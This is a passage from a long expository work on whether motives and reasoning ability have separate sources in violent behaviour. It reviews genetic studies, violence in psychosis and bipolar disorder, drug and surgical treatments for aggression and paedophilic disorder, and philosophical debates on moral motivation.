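Twin studies are another way to investigate whether motives and ability have separate sources. *Post-traumatic stress disorder and the risk of violent crime conviction in Sweden* cites twin studies that put the heritability of violent crime at 50% to 60%, which means that genetic differences account for roughly half of the differences between people in their tendency towards it. This estimate doesn't show whether anger itself evolved, because features that nearly everyone inherits, such as a hypothalamus, add almost nothing to heritability.

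More recent studies examine DNA directly. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of common genetic variants, one at a time, to see whether people who carry each variant tend to score higher or lower on a trait. Each variant usually has a tiny effect, so the samples have to be very large.

Perline Demange and her colleagues used this approach in 2021 to divide the genetic influences on education into two parts. They started with a study of how long 1.1 million people had stayed in education and another of how about 258,000 people had performed on cognitive tests. For each variant, in simplified form,

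effect on education = *k* × effect on test performance + remainder

where *k* is the same for every variant. A variant that improves test scores should lengthen education by a predictable amount. Whatever effect is left over belongs to the remainder, which Demange and her colleagues called "non-cognitive". They estimated that it accounted for 57% of the genetic variance in education.

Genetic correlations help show what the non-cognitive part of educational attainment is. A genetic correlation measures how far the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another, on a scale from −1 (they lower it) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1. According to *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment*, the non-cognitive part had positive genetic correlations with conscientiousness and agreeableness, while the cognitive part had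 negative correlations or none. The non-cognitive part also had positive correlations with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The correlation with bipolar disorder fits the suspicion that drive partly explained the excellent grades of some Swedish boys who were later diagnosed with the disorder.

This does not prove that motivation and intelligence are genetically independent, because the subtraction makes the two parts uncorrelated by design, whatever their true relationship. The study does show that the tests did not measure a large part of what keeps people in education. That part could include curiosity and persistence, but also family circumstances, since children inherit their parents' genes and often their advantages.

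The subtraction was also incomplete. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that Demange's measure of cognition relied on a single short test, which can't have captured all of intelligence. The supposedly non-cognitive part still had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with other intelligence tests, so some of it was cognitive. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* addressed this by adding tests of memory, speed, reaction time and executive function to its measure of cognition.

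Genetic research on anti-social behaviour itself has been slower, because few large studies measure it. In 2022, Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues combined data on 85,359 people and found the first variants reliably associated with a broad measure of anti-social behaviour. The variants were in FOXP2, a gene better known for its role in speech. The genetic correlation between anti-social behaviour and intelligence was −0.40.

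This correlation is the strongest evidence here against a complete separation. It is much larger than the correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ, though the two measure different things. Its square is 0.16, so about 84% of the genetic variation in anti-social behaviour would be unrelated to intelligence. The overlap could also arise without a shared brain mechanism. Genetic variants that make schoolwork harder could lead a boy to fail, drop out and fall in with older boys who steal cars. The variants would then affect his behaviour through his experience at school, and a better school might prevent this.

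### Violence in mental illness

If emotion causes much violence, illnesses that disturb emotion should affect how violent people are. On average they do, but far less than many people believe. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) summarises the evidence on schizophrenia and related disorders: most people with these disorders are never violent, the absolute risk is low, and much of the excess risk comes from those who also misuse alcohol or drugs.

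The meta-analysis *Schizophrenia and Violence* compared people with psychosis with the general population. Their odds of violence (the chance of being violent divided by the chance of not being violent) were 2.1 times as high if they did not misuse substances, and 8.9 times as high if they did. If 2% of the general population were violent over some period, these ratios would imply about 4% of people with psychosis who did not misuse substances and about 15% of those who did.

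Substance misuse could contribute to violence directly, because alcohol weakens self-control, or it could be a sign of traits that also lead to violence. A man who was reckless and aggressive at 15 is more likely both to take drugs and to hit people, whether or not he later becomes psychotic. Some patients therefore have anti-social motives that predate their illness. *Pathways to violent behavior during first episode psychosis* (2013) found that persistently high delinquency since childhood appeared to increase violence during the first episode independently of the risks from psychosis.

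Comparing siblings helps separate the effects of psychiatric illness from those of family background, as it did for intelligence. *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence* compared about 250,000 Swedish people with psychiatric disorders with their siblings who had none. The patients were three to four times as likely to commit violence, and their risk of being victims of it was raised by about as much. Schizophrenia was the strongest risk factor for committing violence. The illnesses, or the lives people lead once they have them, therefore seem to matter beyond upbringing. But siblings share only part of their genetic risk, so this comparison, like Frisell's, doesn't fully control for genes.

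Affective illnesses are a useful contrast because mania raises drive and depression lowers it, sometimes in the same person. *Homicide in Relation to Mental Illness* describes a South Korean study of bipolar disorder in which the manic phase accounted for 45.3% of violent offences and the depressive phase for 6.9%. Both phases impair thinking to some extent, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Mania's greater energy and irritability are more plausible causes, although substance misuse may again explain part of the risk.

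People with depression can still commit the most serious violence. Among the South Korean patients who offended, 92.3% of those who were depressed had killed, compared with 61.1% of those who were manic. These percentages describe a small and unusual group, and people with depression alone rarely kill. They made up 2% of homicide offenders in Australian and Swedish studies.

### Delusions and anger

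People don't act on a belief, even a delusional one, unless they also want something. A man convinced his neighbour is poisoning his water might move out, call the police or attack the neighbour. In 2013, Jeremy Coid and his colleagues asked whether anger explains why some people with delusions are violent and others aren't.

Researchers interviewed 458 patients in East London who were having their first episode of psychosis. Psychiatric News (2013) reports that 62% had not been violent in the previous year, 26% had committed minor violence and 12% serious violence. Only delusions of being spied on, persecuted or conspired against were significantly associated with serious violence, and they were linked to it through the anger they caused. *Violence in Psychosis*, a summary on Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatry, adds that delusions accompanied by fear, anxiety or elation had no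 link with violence, and that those accompanied by depression were associated with less of it.

The Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Anger due to delusions may explain violent behavior in patients with psychosis* quotes estimates that 30.8% of minor violence and 55.9% of serious violence would disappear if no patient became angry because of a delusion. These estimates assume that the anger causes the violence, and they adjust for drug use, antisocial personality disorder and each patient's general proneness to anger.

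That condition about causes is hard to check. Only about 55 of the patients had been seriously violent, and the researchers were asking about the past. A man who has stabbed his neighbour may later say he was angry, since anger makes sense of what he did. NEJM Journal Watch reports that antisocial personality disorder was almost six times as common among the seriously violent as among the non-violent, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large difference.

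Simone Ullrich, Coid and colleagues returned to the question in 2014 with data on 1,136 American psychiatric patients whom researchers had followed after discharge. According to *A systematic review on the relationship between antisocial, borderline and narcissistic personality disorder diagnostic traits and risk of violence*, delusions in one ten-week period did not predict violence in the next. But within the same period, persecutory delusions were associated with violence, again through anger. Patients who believed they had special gifts or powers were at higher risk of serious violence whatever emotion the belief caused.

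Timing matters because delusions and anger can both fade within weeks, so a belief recorded in March may be gone by the time of a fight in June. This may explain why *Psychotic Experiences and Risk of Violence Perpetration and Arrest*, which followed a general population for six years, found that delusions at the start did not predict physical violence. However, measuring delusions and violence in the same period makes it harder to know which came first, because someone who has been in a fight has more reason to think that people are against him.

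*Paranoid Ideation and Violence* combined seven population surveys and found the same pattern in people who were mostly not patients. After the researchers adjusted for other symptoms and disorders, suspicion of others was associated with violence, but other psychotic-like experiences were not.

If Coid and Ullrich are right, many violent patients have a normal motive and a false belief. On the bargaining theory, anyone would be angry with a neighbour who really was poisoning the water. The anger of a patient who falsely believes this would then be working normally but responding to false information. This is close to Locke's view that mad people reason correctly from false premises.

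A man who is already angry may also be quicker to conclude that others are plotting against him, and his anger may be part of the delusion rather than a response to it. According to Psychiatric News' *Threat Delusions Linked to Violence in First-Episode Psychosis*, doctors could treat the anger separately if it is a response, but would have to treat both at once if it is part of the delusion. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum commented that treating the anger was worth testing, but that doctors should not neglect the delusions.

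General ability does not seem to determine the outcome either. *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence* reports on 55 patients in a forensic hospital, whose average cognitive score was 2.4 SDs below that of healthy people. But those who had killed did not differ significantly from those who had committed other violence in cognition or symptom severity. As the title indicates, the researchers suggest that how patients judge right and wrong links their symptoms to violence.

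Parents who kill a child during psychosis are the hardest cases for any explanation based on anger. *When severe violence becomes a script* notes that some of them kill because they believe they are protecting the child or doing what they must. A mother who is certain that kidnappers are coming to torture her son may kill him to spare him. Her motive is pro-social by the definition used earlier, since she wants what she thinks is best for him. A drug that weakened her delusion might have saved him, but removing her anger would not have.

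## Treatments that aim to reduce aggression or sexual drive

If anger causes much violence, a treatment that lowers anger should make people less violent. Doctors have tried to do this with surgery and drugs, and have also tried to suppress sexual drive in men at risk of abusing children. Unlike illnesses and accidents, these treatments target a motive on purpose. However, few of the trials checked whether patients could still learn and reason as well as before.

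### Leucotomy and what the tests missed

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began cutting the connections between psychiatric patients' frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, a procedure he called leucotomy. According to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, his first 20 patients had severe depression, anxiety or aggression, and he reported that 14 improved substantially. In 1937 he described the operation as "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events.

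The Americans Walter Freeman and James Watts developed a more destructive version, the lobotomy, and reported some success in reducing aggression. According to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, they advised it only for severe cases that had resisted other treatment, but other doctors used it indiscriminately, partly to relieve overcrowded asylums. *Family influence and psychiatric care* reports that surgeons in England and Wales operated on over 10,000 patients between 1942 and 1954.

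Early test results suggested that lobotomy left intelligence intact. *Prefrontal Lobotomy* reported no consistent change in an index of mental impairment calculated for eight patients before and after surgery. But several were already impaired before surgery, so an improvement in their illness could have hidden some damage from the operation. Few other researchers had tested patients before the operation, and those who had usually did so only once, so they couldn't tell how much practice had raised the later scores.

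*After Leucotomy* describes a more careful study of 27 patients, most of whom had obsessional or depressive illness. The patients took a wide range of tests before the operation, and again three and nine months afterwards. They tended to become less neurotic, but changes in their test scores were barely related to how much their illness improved.

Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield studied a patient, K.M., whose violence ended after Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes. K.M. scored higher on IQ tests after the surgery than before it. *Hebb and Cattell* recounts that Hebb and Penfield still concluded that the available tests could not reveal the damage. They suggested studying how patients learned in social situations, coped with drastic change, showed initiative and organised their affairs.

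Leucotomy often damaged these abilities. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists loss of will, indifference, poor control of social behaviour and trouble with planning among its effects. A man might do as well as before on a vocabulary test but no longer write to his sister unless a nurse handed him a pen.

Surgeons also operated on people who had severe pain but no mental illness. Many stopped caring about the pain and were no longer anxious. The operation seems to have made things in general matter less to them, so it was a poor way to remove anger alone. A doctor quoted in *Family influence and psychiatric care* thought that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

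Problems with consent made the results harder to judge. Doctors usually decided both what was best for the patient and whether the operation had worked. A patient who had lost her initiative was unlikely to complain about it, so staff could record her as improved mainly because she had become less trouble.

### Operations on the amygdala and hypothalamus

From the 1960s, some surgeons tried to reduce severe aggression by destroying much smaller areas, in the amygdala or the back of the hypothalamus. Patients often also had epilepsy or a severe intellectual disability, which made it hard to measure any effect on their thinking. The surgeons could not undo the damage if it made a patient worse.

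Deep brain stimulation is easier to reverse because doctors can adjust or switch off the current from the implanted electrodes. *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation* estimates that about 30% of psychiatric patients with aggressive behaviour do not respond to standard treatment. In such patients, surgeons have mostly stimulated the posterior hypothalamus.

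Surgeons who treat aggression by stimulating the hypothalamus target a different part from the one that makes mice attack when stimulated. The rapid pulses they use may also disrupt a circuit's normal activity rather than simply excite it.

*Deep brain stimulation may be a viable option* followed 12 patients with neurodevelopmental disorders whose severe, impulsive aggression had not improved enough with drugs or psychological treatment. Their aggression scores were much lower six months after surgery, and lower still at 12 and 18 months. This suggests the treatment worked, but the study had no comparison group. Families tend to seek surgery when things are at their worst, so some of the improvement might have happened without it.

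Neuropsychologists also examined the patients, but the main measure was aggression. A person with a severe intellectual disability may score near the bottom of a memory test before surgery, which leaves little room to detect a loss. Such patients often cannot give consent, so a parent has to decide for them. If the same parent later reports how often the patient hits people, the parent's hope that the operation was worthwhile could affect the answer. Doctors could reduce this problem by switching the current on and off without telling the family when it is on.

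### Lithium in prisoners

The National Research Council's *Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994) recounts that in 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade recommended lithium over leucotomy for "ungovernable tempers". Lithium is now best known for treating bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist Michael Sheard wanted to know whether it could also reduce violence in people who were not psychotic.

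After a promising trial with 12 prisoners, Sheard and his colleagues ran a larger one in 1976, described in *The effect of lithium on impulsive aggressive behavior in man*. The 66 prisoners were aged 16 to 24 and had long histories of impulsive aggression. Each took lithium or a placebo daily for up to three months, and neither the prisoners nor the researchers were supposed to know which. The men on lithium committed significantly fewer violent violations of prison rules than those on the placebo.

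This is good evidence that the drug changed conduct, because the researchers counted violent incidents instead of relying on how angry the men said they were. However, the comparison may not have stayed completely blind. Lithium can cause nausea, thirst and trembling hands, so some prisoners and guards could have guessed who was taking it.

The National Academies, which include the council, say that the doses used in prisoners did not impair cognition. But prison staff who would notice severe damage might miss a loss of a few IQ points. To detect a loss that small, researchers would have to compare test scores before and during treatment in both groups.

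In *Evaluation of 'Informed Consent' With Volunteer Prisoner Subjects*, Marini, Sheard and Bridges (1976) checked whether the men in a three-year lithium study in a Connecticut prison had understood what they had agreed to. Every man had signed a consent form. The researchers gave them an unannounced questionnaire at the end of the study and found that about a third were well informed about all the key points, another third knew enough to have given informed consent, and the remaining third knew too little.

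Marini and colleagues found little coercion but advised against risky or long experiments on prisoners. The weak consent is mainly an ethical problem, but it also affects the evidence, because a man who doesn't know what the drug is for, or which side effects to expect, is less likely to report that it has made him feel dull.

Animal experiments suggest that lithium reduces only some kinds of aggression. According to the National Research Council, it reduces attacks by isolated mice and by animals defending their territory, but does not affect maternal aggression or the killing of prey. A drug that only made animals weak or sleepy should reduce all of these. But lithium can also make animals feel sick, and they learn to avoid whatever they associate with the sickness. After one meal of sheep meat laced with lithium, coyotes stopped attacking sheep. Some of lithium's effect on aggression could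 therefore come from nausea, at least at higher doses.

### Angry violence and planned violence

Drugs seem to work better against reactive than proactive aggression. *Impulsivity and Stillness* describes a study in which phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, reduced impulsive but not premeditated aggression among prisoners in Texas. *A Proposed Algorithm for the Pharmacotherapy of Impulsive Aggression* (2015) concludes that drugs are not effective when aggression is mostly premeditated and does not result from a major mental disorder.

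We would expect this if these drugs mainly reduce angry outbursts. A mugger who chooses his victims calmly has no outburst to suppress. If he took phenytoin, he might get into fewer bar fights but still rob just as many people.

There is little evidence on planned aggression, because many researchers did not record whether the aggression they were treating was planned or impulsive. *A Proposed Algorithm for the Pharmacotherapy of Impulsive Aggression* draws on a review of 55 drug studies, of which only 23 met its basic standards and ten counted as higher quality. Some of the best studies included both sexes, but none included only women, so nobody had properly tested whether women respond differently. The US regulator had not approved any drug for impulsive aggression.

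### Sertraline in violent offenders

The largest trial of this kind tested sertraline, an antidepressant. Sertraline is an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor), a drug that slows the removal of the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between brain cells. Violent and impulsive people tend to have lower levels of a substance produced when the body breaks down serotonin, so researchers thought an SSRI might help. In a small pilot study, men reported less anger and fewer assaults after three months on sertraline, but all of them knew they were taking it.

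*Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) reports on 630 men in New South Wales, Australia. All had at least two convictions for violence and scored highly on an impulsiveness questionnaire. Everyone took sertraline for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 319 men to continue and 311 to switch to a placebo without knowing it. They used court records to see who reoffended, so they had results even for men who dropped out.

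| Men convicted of an offence committed during follow-up | Sertraline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Violent offence within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Violent offence within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Domestic violence offence within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% |
| Domestic violence offence within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% |

Sertraline made no difference to violent offending overall. The domestic violence results are more promising, but the 12-month difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned the 24-month comparison in advance. Only about half of the domestic offences were violent offences, and the rest included damaging property and breaking protective orders. Butler and colleagues suggest that violence at home may involve more emotion than other violence, and so respond better to the drug. The men on sertraline were somewhat less likely to report drinking,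 which could have reduced violence at home without any direct effect on anger.

The trial was a weak test of the drug because most of the men stopped taking it. In each group, 58% were still taking their tablets regularly after ten weeks, and about 25% after a year. If sertraline reduced violent offending by a third in men who took it, and 40% of the men took it for long enough to benefit, the overall rate would fall by 3 percentage points (22.5 × 1/3 × 0.4), from 22.5% to 19.5%. That difference is well within the trial's margin of error.

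After 22 weeks, the men's average score on a questionnaire about anger, irritability and assault had fallen by about 25 points in both groups, from a typical starting score of 72. The drug therefore did not have the effect on anger that the researchers had hoped for. Both groups had regular contact with nurses, psychologists and psychiatrists, which may have helped, and all the men had taken sertraline for the first month. However, only about 40% of the men completed the questionnaire at both times, and the angriest may have been the first to leave.

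The drug did not reduce anger more than the placebo did, so we can't tell from this trial whether violence ends when anger goes away. The trial also did not test memory or reasoning.

Many of the men came to the trial through magistrates, lawyers or parole officers. They consented, but some may have joined to make a good impression in court rather than to become less angry, which could help explain why so many stopped taking their tablets. Sheard's prisoners had staff nearby to supervise their medication, which may be one reason his results were better.

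### Escitalopram in healthy volunteers

Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, did measure cognition thoroughly. They gave 32 healthy adults in Copenhagen daily escitalopram, another SSRI, and gave 34 others a placebo. The average IQ was about 112 in both groups. After an average of 26 days, the volunteers took tests of both hot and cold cognition. Blood tests confirmed that the drug group had been taking escitalopram.

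The two groups did not differ significantly in memory, attention, mental flexibility or the ability to stop themselves from responding. Their results were also similar on "hot" tasks, which involve emotion, including the Ultimatum Game and a test of moral judgement. But two learning tasks suggested that rewards and punishments had less influence on the choices of people taking escitalopram.

In one task, the volunteers had to work out from unreliable feedback which option usually paid, and notice when this changed. Langley and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. If someone has learned to give two options the values *A* and *B*, then in simplified form the chance of choosing the first is

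*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*A* − *B*)))

where *β* is the person's sensitivity to reinforcement. Suppose *A* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.2. Someone with a *β* of 5 will choose the better option about 95% of the time, but someone with a *β* of 2 will choose it only about 77% of the time. Both know equally well which option is better, but the second person acts on this knowledge less consistently.

On average, *β* was 2.8 lower in people taking escitalopram than in the placebo group, though the uncertainty was large (90% interval 0.4 to 5.3). They seemed to learn from rewards and punishments as quickly as the placebo group. In the second task, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward, but both groups planned ahead equally well.

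This is fairly good evidence that a drug can weaken the influence of rewards and punishments while leaving cold cognition intact, at least for a few weeks. However, ordinary measures of performance on the first task, such as the number of errors, did not differ significantly between the groups, so the effect appeared only in the model. A person whose choices depend less on reward may also learn less over several years, because she has less reason to keep practising.

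The timing of the tests also matters. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* compared a single dose of the same size with a placebo in 66 healthy people. The drug made people worse at learning and less flexible, but better at stopping a response. Some early effects may therefore disappear as the brain adapts.

*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* found that three weeks of escitalopram reduced learning from punishment in another task. If this also happens outside the laboratory, it could be a disadvantage when treating violent people. The two young adults who became anti-social after early brain damage also seemed to respond too little to punishment.

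### Emotional blunting

Many people who take antidepressants say their emotions have become weaker or they no longer care about things that used to matter. Doctors call this emotional blunting. A woman might feel much less miserable on an SSRI, but feel almost nothing at her daughter's graduation. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* puts the typical rate at about 40% to over 60% of patients. About 60% reported it in a survey of 1,829 people taking antidepressants, and 71% did in a survey of 953. People with a complaint may be more willing to answer such surveys, so the survey figures could be too high.

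Blunting seems to extend beyond unpleasant emotions. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a study of patients whose SSRI had caused sexual problems. They reported weaker feelings than usual on 12 of 18 questionnaire items, with the largest reductions in sexual interest, pleasure and erotic dreams. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* also describes loss of motivation and indifference to other people. It cites a study of 316 patients in which 35% stopped treatment because of blunting.

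If SSRIs also reduce anger, they may do so partly by reducing emotion in general. That would make them a poor way to remove anti-social motives while keeping pro-social ones. The man who no longer wants to ruin his former business partner might also visit his friend in hospital less often.

Depression can cause the same symptoms, so it is hard to tell whether the drugs are responsible. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, describe blunting as common in depression itself. Two of the three worked for Lundbeck, which sells antidepressants and so has an interest in the answer. But the problem is real, because patients may become better at noticing an earlier apathy as their mood improves, as *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline* points out.

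Langley's volunteers were not depressed, so depression cannot explain their results. Those taking escitalopram also reported more trouble reaching orgasm than those taking a placebo. Langley and colleagues think weaker sensitivity to reward may help explain blunting, and reduced pleasure may help explain the sexual problems. SSRIs could also affect orgasm in other ways, though. The two groups did not differ on the study's other questionnaires, which covered mood and personality, so the drug probably had only a small effect on the volunteers' daily lives.

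### Suppressing testosterone

Doctors sometimes prescribe SSRIs because of their sexual side effects, as *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management* discusses. Drugs that suppress testosterone reduce sexual drive more directly. One of them, the prostate cancer drug degarelix, lowers testosterone to the level of a castrated man within three days.

*Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of degarelix in 52 Swedish men with paedophilic disorder, a recurrent sexual attraction to young children that causes distress or other harm. This attraction is an anti-social motive by the definition used earlier, even if the man bears children no ill will, because acting on it with a child exploits the child. The men had sought help through a telephone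 helpline, and most had no conviction for a sexual offence. Half received a dose of the drug by injection, and half received a placebo.

The researchers could not ethically wait to see who abused a child, so they made a risk score from five parts, each worth 0 to 3 points. After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo. The average fell 1.8 points more with degarelix, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the men did not reach the 5-point reduction the researchers had set in advance as clinically important. The table shows the average for each part at the start and after ten weeks.

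| Part of the risk score | Degarelix | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Paedophilic disorder | 2.4 → 0.8 | 2.6 → 2.1 |
| Sexual preoccupation | 1.6 → 0.4 | 1.6 → 1.2 |
| Self-rated risk of abusing a child | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.9 |
| Poor self-regulation | 1.5 → 1.4 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Low empathy | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.8 |

Only the first two parts changed significantly more with degarelix than with the placebo. After ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men given degarelix said they felt no sexual attraction to minors, compared with three of the 26 given the placebo.

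The self-regulation score came from a computer test of attention, impulsiveness and vigilance, so the trial measured some cold cognition, and the drug did not appear to harm it. The researchers measured IQ only at the start, and the typical score was about 100. One man in each group complained that his thinking had got worse. These results are encouraging, but ten weeks is too short to reveal slow effects of low testosterone.

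Degarelix reduced sexual motives without a measurable loss of empathy or attention, but its effect was not limited to the harmful sexual motive. Testosterone also supports sexual desire for adults, so a man might lose sexual interest in his wife as well as in children. Eleven men in the degarelix group reported unwanted effects on their sexuality, compared with four in the placebo group. Even so, 15 of the men given degarelix wanted another injection.

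Other side effects were common. Twenty-two of the 25 men given the drug had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of the 26 given the placebo, so many could probably guess which injection they had received. This matters because most of the risk score depended on the men's own reports. Eleven men had raised liver enzymes, and two went into hospital with increased suicidal thoughts. One of them already had such thoughts before treatment, and over a third of all the men were depressed at the start.

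Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared their risk score with actual abuse, so it isn't clear how many offences the treatment would prevent. Their findings also come from men who wanted help and had little to gain by lying, whereas some countries and US states impose similar treatment as part of a sentence. A man whose release from prison depends on saying that his desires have gone has a strong reason to say so, whether or not the drug has worked.

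## Philosophical arguments about reason and motivation

Many of the Swedish men who volunteered for the degarelix trial presumably believed that abusing a child is wrong. They asked for help because they doubted that this belief would be enough to stop them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief alone can move anyone to act. If it can, a person might lose both anger and sympathy and still behave well because she understood what was right. If it can't, an intellect with no desires would do nothing, good or bad.

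### Hume and the rationalists

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but the desire itself has to come from something else. For example, a man may be certain that an antibiotic will cure his infection, but his certainty won't make him take it unless he wants to get better or wants something else it would bring him.

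Modern followers of Hume think that a belief needs a desire's help to produce an action, because beliefs and desires do different jobs and no single state can do both towards the same thing. Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, illustrate the two jobs with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a shopper who carries a grocery list and a detective who follows him, listing what he buys. If butter is on both lists but not in the cart, the shopper changes the cart and the detective changes her list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should change to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because it leads a person to change the world.

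Their opponents reply that one mental state might do both jobs, each directed at a different thing. A kind woman's belief that her neighbour ought to have help could also be her desire that he get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), some of these philosophers think a moral belief motivates directly, and others think it produces a new desire, which then motivates.

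*Depression and the Good* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), describes the rationalist side's most famous example, Immanuel Kant's depressed philanthropist. He can no longer feel sympathy for anyone but helps people because it is his duty. If such a man could exist, pro-social conduct could survive the loss of pro-social emotion. But the example is hypothetical, and a Humean would say that the man must at least want to do his duty.

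Asking people about their motives does not settle the dispute. A woman who hands in a wallet full of cash will probably say she did it because it was right, not because she wanted to, but she could easily be wrong, since people often misjudge their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a review by Schroeder, Roskies and Nichols, who compared several theories of moral motivation with textbook neuroscience. They concluded that the evidence fits Hume or Aristotle better than Kant, because beliefs do not seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. They also found problems for the theory that emotions drive moral action, because the brain's emotional system is closely linked to the system behind voluntary action but seems to be distinct from it.

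Hume held that a mind needs some desires before it will do anything, but these desires need not be emotions. They are closer to what psychologists call motivation, such as a student's wish to pass an exam. So even if Hume was right, it doesn't follow that a mind must feel rage, or anything else, in order to act.

### Whether a moral judgement always motivates

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists deny this. They accept that moral judgements usually come with motivation, but think the link depends on other things people happen to want, such as to be fair or to help their friends.

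The philosopher Michael Smith supports internalism with an example. Two people are discussing whether to give money to famine relief, and one convinces the other that he should. Then a collector knocks on the door. We expect the man to feel some inclination to give, and if he feels none, we suspect that he has changed his mind or was never really convinced. He may still keep his money because he wants it more than he wants to give. This is consistent with internalism, which requires only that he have some motivation to give.

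Internalism and Hume's theory together lead to a surprising conclusion:

1. Whoever sincerely judges an action right is somewhat motivated to do it.
2. Beliefs alone neither motivate anyone nor produce anything that does.
3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

Some philosophers accept this and treat moral judgements as attitudes that resemble desires. Rationalists usually avoid it by rejecting Hume's theory, and externalists by rejecting internalism.

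According to internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that cruelty is wrong and be completely indifferent to it. If internalism is false, a brilliant person might know everything about right and wrong and not care about it at all. Internalists claim that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is necessary, so a single real exception would refute them. Their critics have looked for one among psychiatric and neurological patients.

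### Depression as a counterexample

Faraci and McPherson trace one version of this argument to Michael Stocker, writing in 1979. Suppose a woman has visited her elderly uncle every Sunday for years. She becomes severely depressed, says that she still ought to go, and stays in bed. The argument then runs:

1. She sincerely judges that she ought to visit him.
2. She has no motivation to visit him.
3. If internalism were true, nobody could be in that position.
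4. So internalism is false.

Alfred Mele later used depression to argue against the view that a moral belief is itself a kind of motivation. According to a comment in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, he reasons that any plausible account of moral belief has to fit the common-sense idea that depression can drain a person's motivation without changing her values.

It is hard to show that the woman has no motivation at all. She may have some, but too little to get her out of bed or for her to notice. In Treadway's button-pressing experiment, even depressed people sometimes chose the hard task. A motive might also exist without having any effect. Faraci and McPherson compare this with a vase in a padded box, which is still fragile although the box keeps it from breaking.

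Cholbi (2011), in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, objects that an imaginary case of depression proves nothing. He argues that, according to the clinical evidence, depressed people are unusually unmotivated only when a judgement concerns their own good. On his account, a depressed woman might stop cooking proper meals for herself but would still be motivated by what she owes her uncle.

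The strong guilt that Dam and colleagues found in depressed patients gives Cholbi some support, since people rarely feel guilty about duties that mean nothing to them. But the woman could lie in bed all Sunday feeling ashamed and still not go. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Ethics for the Depressed*, describes a friend who is unable to act during bouts of listlessness but is dissatisfied with doing nothing. Such a person may still want to act but lack whatever normally turns a wish into an action.

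The argument from depression may prove too much. A depressed man may badly want to hear his daughter sing and still not manage to leave the house, but nobody concludes that wanting is not a motive. Swartzer (2015) makes a similar objection in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*. In his view, the argument depends on a general assumption about motivational states that would count against desires as well as moral judgements.

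The woman's judgement may not be normal either. Depressed people tend to blame themselves too much, so her "I ought to go" may express self-reproach more than a considered view of her duties. Depression therefore clearly shows that people can fail to do what they think they should, but it is poor evidence that anyone makes normal moral judgements without any motivation. It is even weaker evidence that anyone makes them without emotion, since the woman may be full of guilt and dread.

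### Patients who know what is right

The philosopher Adina Roskies thought that brain damage provided better examples. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, called patients with ventromedial damage "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She argued as follows:

1. These patients sincerely make normal moral judgements.
2. Their judgements do not motivate them.
3. So a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it.

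She supported the first claim by pointing out that the patients reason normally about moral questions and give the usual answers. Her evidence for the second was their behaviour and that they do not sweat as other people do in response to emotionally charged material.

Roskies also objected to a common defence of internalism. Many internalists say that moral judgements motivate everyone who is rational, and that people who don't act on theirs are irrational. Roskies argued that if being rational simply means wanting to do what one judges best, this is true by definition and we learn nothing interesting about moral judgement from it. Faraci and McPherson suggest a less trivial version, in which being rational means having attitudes that fit together. By that standard, the depressed woman would be irrational because she also fails to do things that she thinks would make her feel better.

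Cholbi (2006) replied that the patients might not believe what they say and might only be reasoning about what would follow if certain moral claims were true. Roskies (2006) answered with an example in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*. Suppose a patient accepts only that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong. He can't say whether selling people is wrong unless he also accepts that enslaving them is wrong. The patients do answer such questions, and they give the same answers as other people.

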